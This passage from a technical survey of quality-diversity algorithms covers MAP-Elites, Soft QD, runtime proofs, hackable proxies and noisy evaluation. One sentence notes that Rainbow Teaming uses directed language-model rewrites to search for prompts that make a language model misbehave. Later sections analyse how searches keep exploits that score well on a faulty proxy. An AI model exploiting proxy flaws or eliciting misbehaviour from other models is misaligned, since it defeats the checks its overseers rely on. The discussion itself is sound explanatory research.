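In tests with simulated walkers, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues found that this rule beat MAP-Elites on QD score where obstacles or the body's mechanics made parts of the grid unreachable, and about matched it where the grid suited the task. They also tested longer descriptors by recording a maze robot's position at more points along its path, and the rule beat MAP-Elites at every length they tried.

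Cells have another drawback, which *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) also raises: behaviour is often continuous, and hard boundaries cut it arbitrarily. On the club's grid, machines of the same mass that throw at 29 and 31 degrees never compete, while those at 31 and 59 degrees do. Soft QD, the method of Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, removes the boundaries by treating each solution as a lamp whose brightness is its objective value f. At a point b in descriptor space, the light is

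v(b) = maxₙ fₙ exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

where bₙ is the descriptor of solution n and σ determines how far its light reaches. The Soft QD score is the total light over the whole space. That total is hard to maximise directly, so their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises a simpler expression derived from a lower bound:

Σₙ fₙ − Σᵢ﹤ⱼ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The first sum rewards high objective values. The second subtracts a penalty for every pair of similar solutions, and γ sets the distance over which the penalty acts. Two solutions that each score 9 and behave identically contribute 18 − 9 = 9, the same as one alone. At a distance of γ they contribute 14.7, and at twice that distance they contribute 17.8. The expression is smooth, so SQUAD can improve the whole set by following the expression's gradient if the objective and the descriptor both have gradients.

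On a task of reproducing a picture with coloured circles, SQUAD's best solution scored 93.6, against 88.8 for the best rival, but its coverage was slightly lower than the leading rival's (5.7% against 5.9%). Dominated Novelty Search did badly in the same study. On an image-generation task, its solutions had negative objective values on average, which made its QD score negative, even in a version with access to the objective's gradient. The ranking of these algorithms seems to depend considerably on the task, and SQUAD and Dominated Novelty Search each did best in the comparison run by their own inventors.

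### Searching over text and programs

MAP-Elites works on anything that can be altered, scored and described. For text and computer code, altering used to be the hard part, because changing random characters turns a paragraph into nonsense and usually stops a program from running. A language model can act as the mutation operator instead, because its rewrites mostly remain readable text or working code.

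Suppose that the club wants an invitation to its annual contest, and describes each draft by its length and its tone, from solemn to joking. The loop barely changes:

1. Draw one of the stored invitations at random.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite it.
3. Ask a judge, usually another language model or the same one with a different prompt, to rate how inviting the new draft is.
4. Count its words with a program, and ask the judge to rate its tone.
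5. Store the draft if its cell is empty or if it has a higher rating than the draft already there.

The request in the second step can also name a target, such as a shorter and funnier version, to steer the mutation toward a particular cell. Rainbow Teaming uses such directed rewrites to find prompts that make a language model misbehave. For programs, the score can come from running the code instead of from a judge, as in AlphaEvolve and similar systems.

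The judge in this example both scores the drafts and classifies their tone, and it can make mistakes in either task. If it overrates flattery, flattering drafts win in every cell. If it misreads tone, it may file five solemn drafts under five different tones, which raises coverage without adding variety. A descriptor that a program can measure exactly, such as the word count, is safer because it avoids this misclassification, though it may miss the differences that readers care about.

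The language model also limits what the search can reach. Random mutation can in principle produce any genome, whereas a model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability. An archive can preserve an unusual draft only after some rewrite has produced it.

### What the designer decides

The descriptor determines which differences the archive protects and, in some cases, whether the search succeeds. Pugh and colleagues compared two descriptors for robots in mazes with several dead ends. One recorded where the robot finished. The other recorded which of four directions the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, giving 1,024 possible combinations. In the two harder mazes, every search that used the finishing position made more progress towards the goal than an ordinary objective-based search, while every search that used only the directions made less.

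Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned if searching for novelty in it also tends to improve the objective. For a robot in a maze, final position is aligned because the robot can't keep finishing in new places without exploring the maze. The directions it faces are not aligned, since it can face in every combination of directions without leaving the first dead end. Users often want variety that isn't aligned, such as creatures with different numbers of legs. For such cases, Pugh and colleagues tested MAP-Elites with two grids, one for the variety the user wants and one with an aligned descriptor, and offered each new candidate to both.

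The size of the cells determines how many solutions compete with one another. With a single cell, MAP-Elites becomes a hill climber, because it keeps one solution and replaces it only with a better one. With extremely small cells, almost every candidate lands in an empty cell, so the objective hardly matters. Small cells also leave fewer evaluations for each cell. Mouret and Clune's soft-robot grid had 16,384 cells (128 × 128). MAP-Elites fell further short of the best known robot in the cells it filled than the other algorithms did in the few cells they explored. One compromise is to begin with large cells and subdivide them during the run.

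Parent selection determines which elites the search builds on most. If the club drew parents in proportion to distance thrown, its 14-metre catapult would reproduce more than four times as often as the 3-metre sling, restoring some of the pressure that drives slings out. A uniform draw avoids this but uses many tests on elites that lead nowhere. Mouret and Clune tried favouring certain cells, such as those next to empty ones, and saw no improvement in preliminary tests. Pugh and colleagues favoured novel elites and found no significant gain in progress through the harder mazes when the descriptor was the finishing position. With the same descriptor, keeping a second, often weaker solution in each cell did help, probably because keeping only one elite per cell can also discard stepping stones.

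### The objective still rules within a cell

Within each cell, MAP-Elites maximises whatever objective the user supplies. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues rewrite it as an ordinary genetic algorithm with adjusted scores, in which the best solution in each cell keeps its score and the others get minus infinity. If an exploit shares a cell with a legitimate solution and scores higher, the algorithm deletes the legitimate one.

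The club's grid shows the effect if the club scores by stopwatch again. If every machine launches its ball at the same speed, the cells for 30 to 60 degrees end up with machines that throw at close to 60, because steeper throws stay up longer. A 45-degree machine throws further but is replaced because its ball lands sooner. With cells five degrees wide, a machine close to 45 degrees would survive, although the club would still have to measure distances to learn that it throws furthest. If the club described its machines by mass alone, every cell would end up with a machine that throws straight up.

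Mouret and Clune found something similar in their soft-robot experiment. Their maps showed a narrow strip of unusually fast robots where about 7% of the available space contained material. These robots were upright sheets one unit thick, and some quirk of the simulator let them outperform thicker bodies. MAP-Elites kept them because they scored well. The strip stood out on every map, although a person had to recognise what it was. Mouret and Clune estimate that finding it with traditional algorithms might have taken hundreds or thousands of runs.

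## Proofs about escaping local optima

A proof about an archive or a niching method can cover a whole class of problems, while an experiment covers only the problems tested. To prove anything, though, theorists usually have to simplify the algorithm and choose problems with a clean structure.

### Counting evaluations

Running-time analysis estimates how many candidates a search must score before it first finds a solution of a stated quality. The count varies from run to run because the search is random, so most theorems bound its average, the expected running time. Much of the arithmetic uses the fact that an event with probability p at each attempt takes an average of 1/p attempts to occur.

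Theorists usually work with strings of n bits. In the simplest problem, OneMax, the score is the number of ones. A hill climber copies its current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. When i zeros remain, the chance of flipping one of them and nothing else is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most en/i evaluations. For 100 bits, these average waits add up to at most about 1,400 evaluations. In general, the total grows no faster than a constant times n log n, written O(n log n).

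The most important distinction is between polynomial times, such as n², and exponential times, such as 2ⁿ. For 100 bits, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many steps for any computer to complete.

All of these proofs define the target as a value of the objective as the user wrote it, so they address premature convergence but not exploits. If an exploit has the highest score, a proof that the search reaches that score also shows that it reaches the exploit.

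### Two equal peaks

TwoMax scores a bit string by the number of its ones or the number of its zeros, whichever is larger. Its two peaks, the all-zeros and all-ones strings, differ in every bit, and the task is to find both. Friedrich, Oliveto, Sudholt and Witt (2009) analysed a version in which one peak is slightly higher. A single hill climber ends on the lower peak about half the time, whereas a search that finds both peaks has always found the higher one. Sudholt (2018) restates their results for equal peaks and adds later results in *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms*.

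The baseline is the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm, which keeps μ strings. At each step it mutates a randomly chosen string, and the child replaces the worst string if it scores at least as well. Each diversity mechanism alters this algorithm as little as possible. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) added the last two mechanisms in the table.

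| Mechanism | Population size or other condition | Does it find both peaks? |
|---|---|---|
| None | μ well below n/log n | Almost never, even in nⁿ⁻¹ steps |
| No identical strings | μ well below √n | Almost never, even in nⁿ⁻² steps |
| No two strings with the same score | Any polynomial μ | Almost never, even in exponential time |
| Deterministic crowding | Any polynomial μ | With probability at least 1 − 2¹⁻ᵘ (u = μ), in O(μn log n) |
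| Fitness sharing | μ of 3 or more | Yes, in O(μn log n) on average |
| Clearing with κ winners per niche | μ of κn²/4 or more | Yes, in O(μn log n) on average |
| Probabilistic crowding | Any μ | Almost never, even in exponential time |
| Restricted tournament over w strings | w of at least 2.5μ ln n | With high probability if μ is large enough, in O(μn log n) |
| Restricted tournament over w strings | μ well below n^(1/w) | Almost never in polynomial time |

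The baseline fails because once one string reaches a peak, say all zeros, its copies take over the population before any mutation finds the other peak, all ones. Escaping then requires a mutation that flips all n bits at once, which happens with probability n⁻ⁿ. Forbidding identical strings hardly helps, because the population can still fill with the all-zeros string and neighbours that contain a single one, which are distinct strings but remain close to the same peak.

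Deterministic crowding succeeds because a child can replace only its own parent. The population therefore consists of μ separate climbs, each equally likely to end on either peak. With ten climbs, the probability that all end on the same peak is 1 in 512. Running a plain hill climber ten times from random starting points gives the same odds for about the same number of evaluations, so the result supports crowding less than it appears to.

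Fitness sharing can lead a population to both peaks even if every string starts on the same slope, which separate climbs can't do. The strings at the top eventually reduce one another's shared fitness so much that the string furthest down the slope survives. The population then spreads back down and climbs the other side. With a population of two, however, both strings end on the same peak more than half the time, and almost always if the two parents produce two children at a time.

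Clearing gives a score of zero to every string that loses within its niche. Selection then doesn't keep the losers on the first peak, so they can drift at random and reach the second. The proof requires a large population, at least 2,500 for 100-bit strings with one winner per niche. It also holds when the two slopes differ in height, whereas the analysis of sharing depends on the absolute scores.

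Unlike the baseline, probabilistic crowding keeps its variety, but its selection is too weak to make much progress. The child competes with its parent, and each wins with a probability proportional to its score. A child that scores 71 beats a parent that scores 70 only 50.4% of the time, so selection is nearly random. Once a string has mostly ones, mutation destroys more ones than it creates. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt prove that the algorithm almost never gets much beyond the score of a random string on either TwoMax or OneMax.

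In restricted tournament selection, the child competes with the most similar of w strings drawn at random from the population. For 100 bits and a population of ten, the condition in the table gives w = 116, so the draw will almost certainly include every member. A small w has the same weakness as De Jong's original crowding.

### Where restarts are not enough

Repeated hill climbs work well on a problem with two peaks but poorly on one that requires a long series of choices. Lässig and Sudholt built a problem of the second kind, which Sudholt describes in his survey. The search has to complete the blocks of a string in order. At the start of each block, a run of ones and a run of zeros earn the same score, so the search is effectively equally likely to begin with either. But the reward for zeros stops at a fixed length, and a search that began with zeros is then stuck unless it flips all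 the rewarded zeros at once.

With 20 blocks, a single climb makes every choice correctly about once in a million runs, and ten separate climbs succeed about once in 100,000. If ten islands exchange their best strings after each block, they fail only if all ten choose wrongly on the same block. The probability of this is 1/1,024 per block, so they complete all 20 about 98% of the time. This calculation is idealised, but Lässig and Sudholt prove the corresponding result that the island model typically needs polynomial time, while separate islands and a single large population both typically need exponential time.

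The islands have to exchange strings at suitable intervals and along enough routes. If they exchange too early, a wrong choice still scores as well as a right one and can spread. The single population fails because it drifts as a whole towards ones or zeros on each block, and eventually drifts the wrong way.

### MAP-Elites against a population of equal size

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compares MAP-Elites with the (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm. The population size μ equals the number of cells in the MAP-Elites archive, and both algorithms start from the same number of random solutions and use the same mutation. They differ only in whether a child competes with the elite of its own cell, as in MAP-Elites, or with the worst member of the whole population, so any difference in performance must come from this rule.

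Their first problem is to choose at most k of n items so that the chosen set X has the highest score f(X). They assume that f is monotone, so adding an item never lowers the score, and submodular, so an item adds less to a set that already contains more:

f(X ∪ {v}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {v}) − f(Y), whenever Y contains all of X and v is not in Y

Camera placement is an example, since a new camera adds less when others already cover part of its view. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time on every instance. The best polynomial-time guarantee is a score of at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum.

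MAP-Elites achieves this guarantee in O(n²(log n + k)) expected evaluations if its descriptor is the number of items chosen. That gives n + 1 cells, one for each set size from 0 to n. Sets with more than k items score −1. The proof follows a path through the cells:

1. Shrink to the empty set. Take the smallest set in the archive. If a mutation removes one of its items, the result belongs to an empty cell and MAP-Elites stores it, however badly it scores. Repeating this fills the cell for size 0 after O(n² log n) expected evaluations.
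2. Add the best item. For any set X of fewer than k items, some item raises the score by at least 1/k of the gap between f(X) and the maximum. The search picks the right parent with probability at least 1/(n + 1) and adds exactly that item with probability at least 1/(en), so this step takes at most en(n + 1) evaluations on average.
3. Repeat up to size k. Each addition leaves at most a share 1 − 1/k of the previous gap. After k additions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the maximum, which is never more than 1/e.

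A better set of the same size may replace an elite, but this never undoes progress. The empty set is a stepping stone, but it scores 0, so a search for high scores has no reason to keep it. Qian and colleagues extend the result to approximately submodular functions. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how close the function is to being submodular, and the guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), which is about 39% for γ = 0.5.

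They then construct an instance on which the (μ+1) algorithm can get stuck. A small version is a complete bipartite graph with 11 vertices on one side and 19 on the other, which gives 209 edges. The task is to choose 11 vertices that together touch as many edges as possible. Choosing all 11 vertices on the smaller side covers every edge. Choosing 11 on the larger side covers only 121 edges, or 58%, and larger instances can be designed to bring this share close to one half.

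| Inspectors moved to the smaller bank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads covered | 121 | 119 | 119 | 121 | 125 | 209 |

A population consisting only of such 121-road solutions improves only when a single mutation moves four inspectors, which takes about 13 million attempts on average. MAP-Elites can keep the 121-road solution in the cell for size 11 while building a better one from smaller sets. The best first and second villages are both on the smaller bank, and the set of ten villages on that bank eventually produces the set of 11 that covers every road. For this instance, the steps of the proof give an upper bound of about 38,000 expected evaluations.

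Qian and colleagues prove that the (μ+1) algorithm needs exponential expected time to do better than the bad solution, but their proof relies on a very rare event. In this event, one initial solution is the bad one, all the others exceed the size limit, and a series of steps then only copies the bad solution. The probability of this is exponentially small, but the wait that follows is long enough to make the average exponential anyway. Similarly, if one run in a million took a trillion evaluations and the rest took a thousand, the average would be about a million, although almost every run would finish in a thousand.

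So the theorem doesn't show how often ordinary runs get stuck, and a user might avoid the problem by restarting slow runs. The guarantee for MAP-Elites does cover ordinary runs, since at least half of all runs must finish within twice the average time. The failure results for TwoMax and the block problem also cover ordinary runs, because they apply to almost every run.

The second problem is set cover, where the goal is to choose sets that together contain all m elements at the lowest total cost. Here the descriptor is the number of elements covered. MAP-Elites finds a solution that costs at most ln m + 1 times the minimum, in expected time polynomial in m, n and the logarithm of the ratio of the highest set cost to the lowest. No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor unless P = NP. The proof again follows a path from cell to cell, and each step here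 adds the set with the lowest cost per newly covered element.

A small case of the hard set cover instance has ten elements. One set contains all ten and costs 2,048, and ten other sets contain one element each and cost 1. The best cover costs 10, while the expensive set alone costs about 205 times as much. Every other cover includes the expensive set and costs even more, so if the population consists only of copies of the expensive set, an improvement requires flipping all 11 bits at once. This proof also relies on a rare start. But random solutions that include the expensive set cover everything and outrank almost all random solutions that leave it out, so ordinary runs may well get stuck this way often.

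### How much the descriptor contributes

In these proofs MAP-Elites imitates the greedy algorithm, which adds the best item at each step. It can do this because the descriptor gives partial solutions of each size a separate place. In the road example, a greedy search tests 30 villages, then 29, and so on, and covers all 209 roads after 275 evaluations instead of thousands. Bossek and Sudholt had already proved the 63% guarantee for exactly submodular functions in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023). They note that an older algorithm with two objectives, the second being set size, achieves it in the same order of time. The guarantee therefore comes from keeping good solutions of every size, and MAP-Elites is one way to do that.

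Other proofs follow the same pattern. To find the network of lowest total weight that connects all the points of a graph, Bossek and Sudholt use the number of disconnected pieces as the descriptor. MAP-Elites then joins pieces with the lowest-weight link available, as Kruskal's algorithm does. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (Dang, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) gives each pair of places in a road network its own cell, which stores the shortest route found between them.

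Every part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so the archive holds useful pieces of longer routes. With mutation alone, MAP-Elites needs on the order of n⁴ evaluations for the hardest networks of n places. If it also recombines routes, joining one from A to B with one from B to C, it needs O(n^3.5 √(log n)) evaluations. This falls to O(n³ log n) if it picks only pairs in which one route ends where the other begins. Dang and colleagues chose this problem because the cells correspond so naturally to what the user wants, and they don't expect to beat the classical algorithms for it.

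Bossek and Sudholt also show that MAP-Elites can overcome deception when its descriptor suits the problem. In a trap function, the score rises with every extra zero, but the all-ones string scores highest, so a hill climber moves away from it. MAP-Elites with one cell for each number of ones finds the best string in O(n² log n) expected evaluations, because it fills every cell regardless of score, and all the strings in a cell score the same.

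The proof fails if zero and one swap meanings at some positions, although the problem is otherwise unchanged. The best string might then have 50 ones out of 100 and share its cell with about 10²⁹ others. Bossek and Sudholt point out that the objective may be deceptive within a single cell, in which case finding the best solution for every cell takes exponential time.

Another problem with wide cells is that they can be hard to reach. On OneMax, if each cell covers w consecutive counts of ones, the elite of the second-lowest cell has 2w − 1 ones, and a mutation must remove w of them at once to reach the lowest cell. The chance of this shrinks roughly as (4/n)ʷ, so the time needed to fill the archive grows exponentially with w. At the other extreme, with one cell for each count of ones, filling all n + 1 cells takes on the order of n² log n evaluations, about n times as many as a hill climber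 needs to find the best string.

Theorists can pick the descriptor that makes a proof work because they know the structure of the problem, but people designing robots usually don't know the structure of theirs.

### Theory of novelty search

The theory of novelty search is less developed. Salehi and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet properly formalised why it succeeds. In 2019 Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx proposed that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform sampling of the reachable behaviour space. Qian and colleagues report that in 2023 Wiegand used nearest-neighbour theory to show that novelty search converges in the space of its archive.

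Uniform sampling would explain why a misleading objective does no harm. If a maze has 2,500 equal squares and each new robot is equally likely to finish in any of them, the search reaches a given square after 2,500 robots on average, regardless of where the objective would have led it. But the search only approaches uniform sampling, and there is no limit here on how long that takes. Sampling final positions uniformly also differs from sampling genomes at random, since most random genomes may produce robots that barely move.

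Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, tested what happens once the search has reached the edges of a limited behaviour space. They took individuals from three simulated tasks, including a maze and a robot arm that pushes a ball, and generated thousands of mutated offspring from each. Then they measured how much of the space the offspring covered and how evenly. Under novelty search, both measures stayed high for all 1,000 generations. Their explanation is that the population is never spread perfectly evenly, so new behaviours can always score well in some thinly occupied region, and parents whose offspring land far from them reach such regions more easily.

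That evidence is experimental, and the mechanism it supports concerns only the space the user chose. Doncieux and colleagues therefore limit their claim to descriptors aligned with the task.

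## What an archive keeps when the score is wrong or noisy

The proofs about archives assume that the score measures exactly what the user wants and that every test of a solution gives the same score. Either assumption can fail. One test of a solution x then gives

score of x = V(x) + b(x) + ε

where V(x) is the true value of x, b(x) is a systematic fault that affects x in the same way every time, and ε is a random error that changes from test to test and averages zero. The proxy is V(x) + b(x), the score without the random error. An exploit has a large b and a small V, whereas a merely lucky solution has had a large ε.

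Suppose the throwing club measures distance with a tape. A gust of wind or a hasty reading produces random error. Measuring to where the ball stops instead of where it lands produces systematic error, because a machine that throws low and fast gains several metres of roll on every attempt. Systematic error does harm when it favours some solutions over others. A tape that added one metre to every throw would also produce systematic error, but it wouldn't change the ranking.

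### Proxies that rank solutions in the wrong order

Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a proxy is hackable depends on which behaviours are possible. They prove that if a system can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, the proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours the same way as the true objective or one of the two gives every behaviour the same value.

Randomness matters because a proxy that ranks individual machines correctly can still misrank a random choice between them. Suppose machines A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. If the club tosses a coin before each throw to choose between A and C, the average true value and average proxy score are both 1.5. The coin toss is therefore truly better than B but has a lower proxy score. Skalse and colleagues also prove that the problem remains even among behaviours that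 score nearly as high as possible on the proxy.

With a finite set of behaviours, some useful proxies are unhackable. The cleaning robot from the same paper has only eight behaviours. If its three rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that assigns them equal value is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 in total, above cleaning the third alone, worth 3.

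The user's own proxy can be unsafe even though an archive holds a finite set of solutions. The definition is also strict, since it counts misranked pairs that no search ever finds. The effect on an archive depends on which misranked pairs the search finds and whether they compete in the same cell.

### An exploit and two honest solutions

Suppose a search finds three solutions. H has a proxy score of 9 and a true value of 9. E is an exploit with a proxy score of 12 and a true value of 1. L has a proxy score of 6 and a true value of 6, and lies in a different cell from the other two. The scores have no random error. The user can pick the final solution by its proxy score or run an independent check on every elite.

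| Arrangement | Solutions kept | Choice by proxy | Choice by independent check | QD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No archive, only the top scorer | E | E (true value 1) | E (true value 1) | – |
| H and E in separate cells | H, E, L | E (true value 1) | H (true value 9) | 27 |
| H and E in the same cell | E, L | E (true value 1) | L (true value 6) | 18 |
| The same, with a second exploit F (proxy 10, true value 0) in L's cell | E, F | E (true value 1) | E (true value 1) | 22 |

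Choosing the solution with the highest proxy score returns E in every row, because that solution is always the elite of its cell. An archive alone therefore gives no protection at this step, but it helps by keeping better solutions for the independent check to find.

When H and E share a cell, the archive keeps E regardless of which one the search finds first. The check can then recover only L, which is worth two-thirds as much as H. In the last row, every cell holds an exploit, so the check can only warn the user. When F replaces L, the archive loses its last useful solution, but the QD score rises from 18 to 22.

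### When variety helps

For an honest solution h to reach the user, the search must first generate it. Then h must survive in its cell, which requires a higher proxy score than every other solution x that the search finds there:

V(h) + b(h) > V(x) + b(x), or equivalently b(x) − b(h) < V(h) − V(x)

An honest solution keeps its cell only if its lead in true value is larger than what its rival gains from the fault in the proxy. E gains 11 points from the fault and H is truly better by only 8, so H loses. An honest solution worth 13 would have survived in the same cell. The search can therefore keep an honest solution either by using a descriptor that puts it in a different cell from E or by finding one good enough to beat E. The user still has to choose among the elites with a check that doesn't share the proxy's fault.

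If two searches test the same candidates, and the check of true value is perfect, keeping an archive can't do worse than keeping only the top scorer, because the archive includes the top scorer. It does better whenever another elite has a higher true value. But an archive also changes which candidates the search produces. If it leads the search to an exploit that a stalled search would have missed, a user who chooses by proxy score ends up worse off.

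The length of the search matters too. Suppose an archive has 25 cells, each with an honest elite, and every test in a cell has a 1% chance of producing an exploit that outscores that elite. After 100 tests per cell, exploits occupy about 63% of the cells, and at least one honest elite almost certainly remains. After 500 tests per cell, the chance that any honest elite remains is about 15%, and after 1,000 it is about 0.1%.

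This calculation treats the cells as independent, which is probably too optimistic. MAP-Elites uses elites from one cell as parents for others, so a trick that works in one cell can spread through the grid just as a useful feature can. Adding more cells offers little protection when the same fault in the score can be exploited in all of them.

An archive is more likely to keep good solutions despite a faulty score if its descriptor tracks the fault. If the club suspects that roll inflates its distances, it can describe each machine by the height of its throw, so that low, rolling throws compete mainly with one another. This is useful when the club doesn't know how much distance the roll adds. If it knew exactly, it could correct the score instead.

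An archive of 1,024 elites needs up to 1,024 independent checks, which may be practical in a second simulator but not with physical machines. Checking only the elites with the highest proxy scores reduces the work, but exploits tend to be among them. A fairer sample would include elites from different parts of the grid, some with modest scores.

### The luckiest solution in each cell

Random error distorts an archive even if the proxy is sound. Suppose all candidates have the same true value and the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 1,000 scores will exceed the true value by about 3.24 on average. This selection bias arises because the search keeps solutions with high scores, and high scores are partly due to luck.

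| Cells | Tests per cell | Average excess of each elite | Average excess in the QD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.51 | 25 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.54 | 154 |

Dividing the tests among more cells reduces how much noise inflates each elite's score, because each elite is the best of fewer candidates. But the QD score sums these errors over all the elites, so its total error grows. The score of the best elite in the whole archive is still 3.24 too high, because that elite is still the best of 1,000.

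Luck can also block real improvements. If luck added 2.51 points to an elite's recorded score, a new solution that is truly two points better will fail to replace it about 70% of the time when the search tests it once. Any solution that does replace the elite must have a higher recorded score, which may also come partly from luck. Over a long run, the recorded scores can therefore keep rising while the true values of the elites improve much less.

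Descriptors can be noisy too. In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) give the example of a robot that walks on all four legs but is recorded as using three because of a faulty sensor reading. This robot may be faster than every real three-legged walker and so displace them from the archive. The archive then appears to contain a three-legged walk when it has none, and loses both quality and variety.

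### How much of an archive survives re-testing

To measure this damage, researchers build a corrected archive. After the search has finished, they test every elite many more times and calculate its typical score and descriptor. They then use these values to fill an empty grid by the usual MAP-Elites rule. The QD-score loss is the fall in QD score divided by the original QD score, so an archive whose QD score falls from 1,000 to 700 has lost 30%.

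In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, Flageat and Cully (2020) added random error to both the score and the descriptor in three tasks: a mathematical function with many peaks, a simulated arm with eight joints and a simulated six-legged robot. The grids had about 10,000 cells, and each run on the first two tasks had 20 million tests. Even so, fewer than 20% of the elites stored by plain MAP-Elites belonged in their recorded cells. This is a severe test of placement because, with so many cells, even a small error in the descriptor can put a solution in the wrong one.

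*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) compares methods on a robot arm and three walking robots, using 1,024 cells and re-testing each elite 512 times. One baseline drew random solutions in every generation and stored them by the MAP-Elites rule, but never mutated the good ones. On a two-legged walker, this baseline had a higher corrected QD score than MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing close variants of its elites until one gets a lucky score. Random sampling gives any one design fewer chances to do this.

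Test results can vary because of measurement error or because some solutions are less reliable than others. A noisy sensor can affect all solutions equally, while a random starting position affects some more than others. For example, a robot that hops on one leg may fall if that leg starts too high. Erratic solutions have an advantage in MAP-Elites because their descriptors vary from test to test, which gives them a chance to enter many cells.

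Plain MAP-Elites is more vulnerable to noise on some tasks than on others. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully, 2022) re-tested elites 50 times on four simulated walking tasks. On three of them, MAP-Elites had a larger QD-score loss than every other method except Deep-Grid, which is designed for noisy tasks. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, its loss was similar to the others. PGA-MAP-Elites, the version with a trained critic, still had the highest QD score after re-testing.

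The same study also tested the robots without random starting positions. All the baseline methods reached lower QD scores on the four-legged robot without them, and Flageat and colleagues suggest that random starts may help these methods explore. But the comparison used uncorrected scores, so lucky evaluations may account for part of the difference.

Testing each solution only once also complicates a comparison in *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022). The paper adapts CMA-MEGA, a differentiable QD algorithm, to walking robots for which no exact gradients are available. Each algorithm tested a million solutions. On the hopper, MAP-Elites had a significantly higher QD score than the version of CMA-MEGA that estimates all its gradients by testing small random changes. But the MAP-Elites solutions were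 less robust, so the higher score is weak evidence that MAP-Elites found better hoppers.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to test each solution several times and use the average. Averaging N tests divides the standard deviation of the random error by √N. If the search uses its 1,000 tests on 40 solutions, with 25 tests each, the best solution's score is only about 0.43 too high instead of 3.24, but the search tries 960 fewer solutions. Other methods are designed to reduce this loss.

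| Method | How it limits luck | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling | Tests every new solution the same number of times and averages the results | Tries far fewer new solutions with the same number of tests |
| Adaptive sampling | Tests a promising newcomer as often as the elite it challenges, and re-tests an elite that wins | Later tests depend on earlier results, so it is hard to run them in parallel |
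| Deep-Grid | Stores many solutions per cell, and a newcomer to a full cell replaces one at random | Selects only weakly for high scores within a cell |
| Archive-sampling | Re-tests every stored solution in each generation | Needs more tests per generation than there are stored solutions |
| Extract-ME | Uses a quarter of its tests on solutions already in the archive | Produces a quarter fewer new solutions per generation |

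Fixed sampling can cause premature convergence. In the 2023 comparison, it filled less of the archive than other methods on the six-legged and four-legged robots, and with the smallest budget it did worse than plain MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully suggest that early walkers are unreliable but useful stepping stones. A single lucky test lets such a walker into the archive, where it can produce better offspring, whereas averaging over many tests keeps it out. They conclude that search should admit diverse solutions first and check them later.

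Deep-Grid does this without repeating any tests. It picks a cell at random, then picks a parent within it, with odds that favour high scores. The offspring always enters the cell that matches its own descriptor. A solution that entered a cell by luck tends to have offspring that land in other cells, so reliable solutions and their near-copies gradually take over the cell. In their 2020 tests on three tasks, Flageat and Cully found that Deep-Grid misjudged only about 20% of its cells and had the highest corrected QD score. A version of adaptive sampling that couldn't move an elite out of the wrong cell did worse than plain MAP-Elites, because its repeated tests protected misplaced elites from replacement.

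Deep-Grid works less well when very different solutions produce similar behaviour. In the 2022 study, each walking robot had about 20,000 network parameters and a descriptor of at most four numbers. In such cases, the scores of neighbours in descriptor space are a poor guide to a solution's true score, and Deep-Grid's QD-score losses stayed close to those of MAP-Elites. A method that estimates gradients from many tests and also tests each stored solution 30 times had smaller losses than the other baselines, but it needs about 10,000 tests to produce one new solution.

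Extract-ME, the method that Flageat and colleagues introduced in 2025, works as follows:

1. Divide the tests for each generation, using 75% for new solutions and 25% for solutions already in the archive.
2. Take the second group out of the archive at random, with higher odds for the best solutions in their cells.
3. Test both groups, and combine each new result with any earlier results for the same solution.
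4. Put all the solutions back according to their updated scores and descriptors, keeping up to eight per cell as reserves.

Extract-ME was compared with five other methods, including plain MAP-Elites, on an arm and three walking robots. Each method had 1,024 tests per generation. Extract-ME beat all the others on the four-legged robot and matched the best of them on the other tasks. Archive-sampling couldn't run on two tasks with 1,024 cells, because it stores two solutions per cell and would need 2,048 tests to re-test a full archive.

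A second experiment added the same procedure to PGA-MAP-Elites. The original algorithm used all 128 tests in each generation on new solutions, while the modified version used 96 on new solutions and 32 on re-testing. With the same total number of tests, the modified version reached a higher corrected QD score on all three tasks.

The results support re-testing some elites during a noisy search, but the best method is less certain. Flageat and Cully worked on the studies that introduced Deep-Grid, Archive-sampling and Extract-ME, and each study found advantages for its own method. The tested version of Extract-ME is also designed only to estimate average performance, so it isn't designed to favor the more reliable of two solutions with the same average score.

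### Why re-testing leaves exploits in place

Re-testing a solution draws a new random error but leaves the systematic fault unchanged. As the number of tests N grows, the average score approaches V(x) + b(x) rather than V(x). E will score about 12 whether it is tested once or 512 times. If the club measures to where the ball stops, ten careful measurements will all include the roll.

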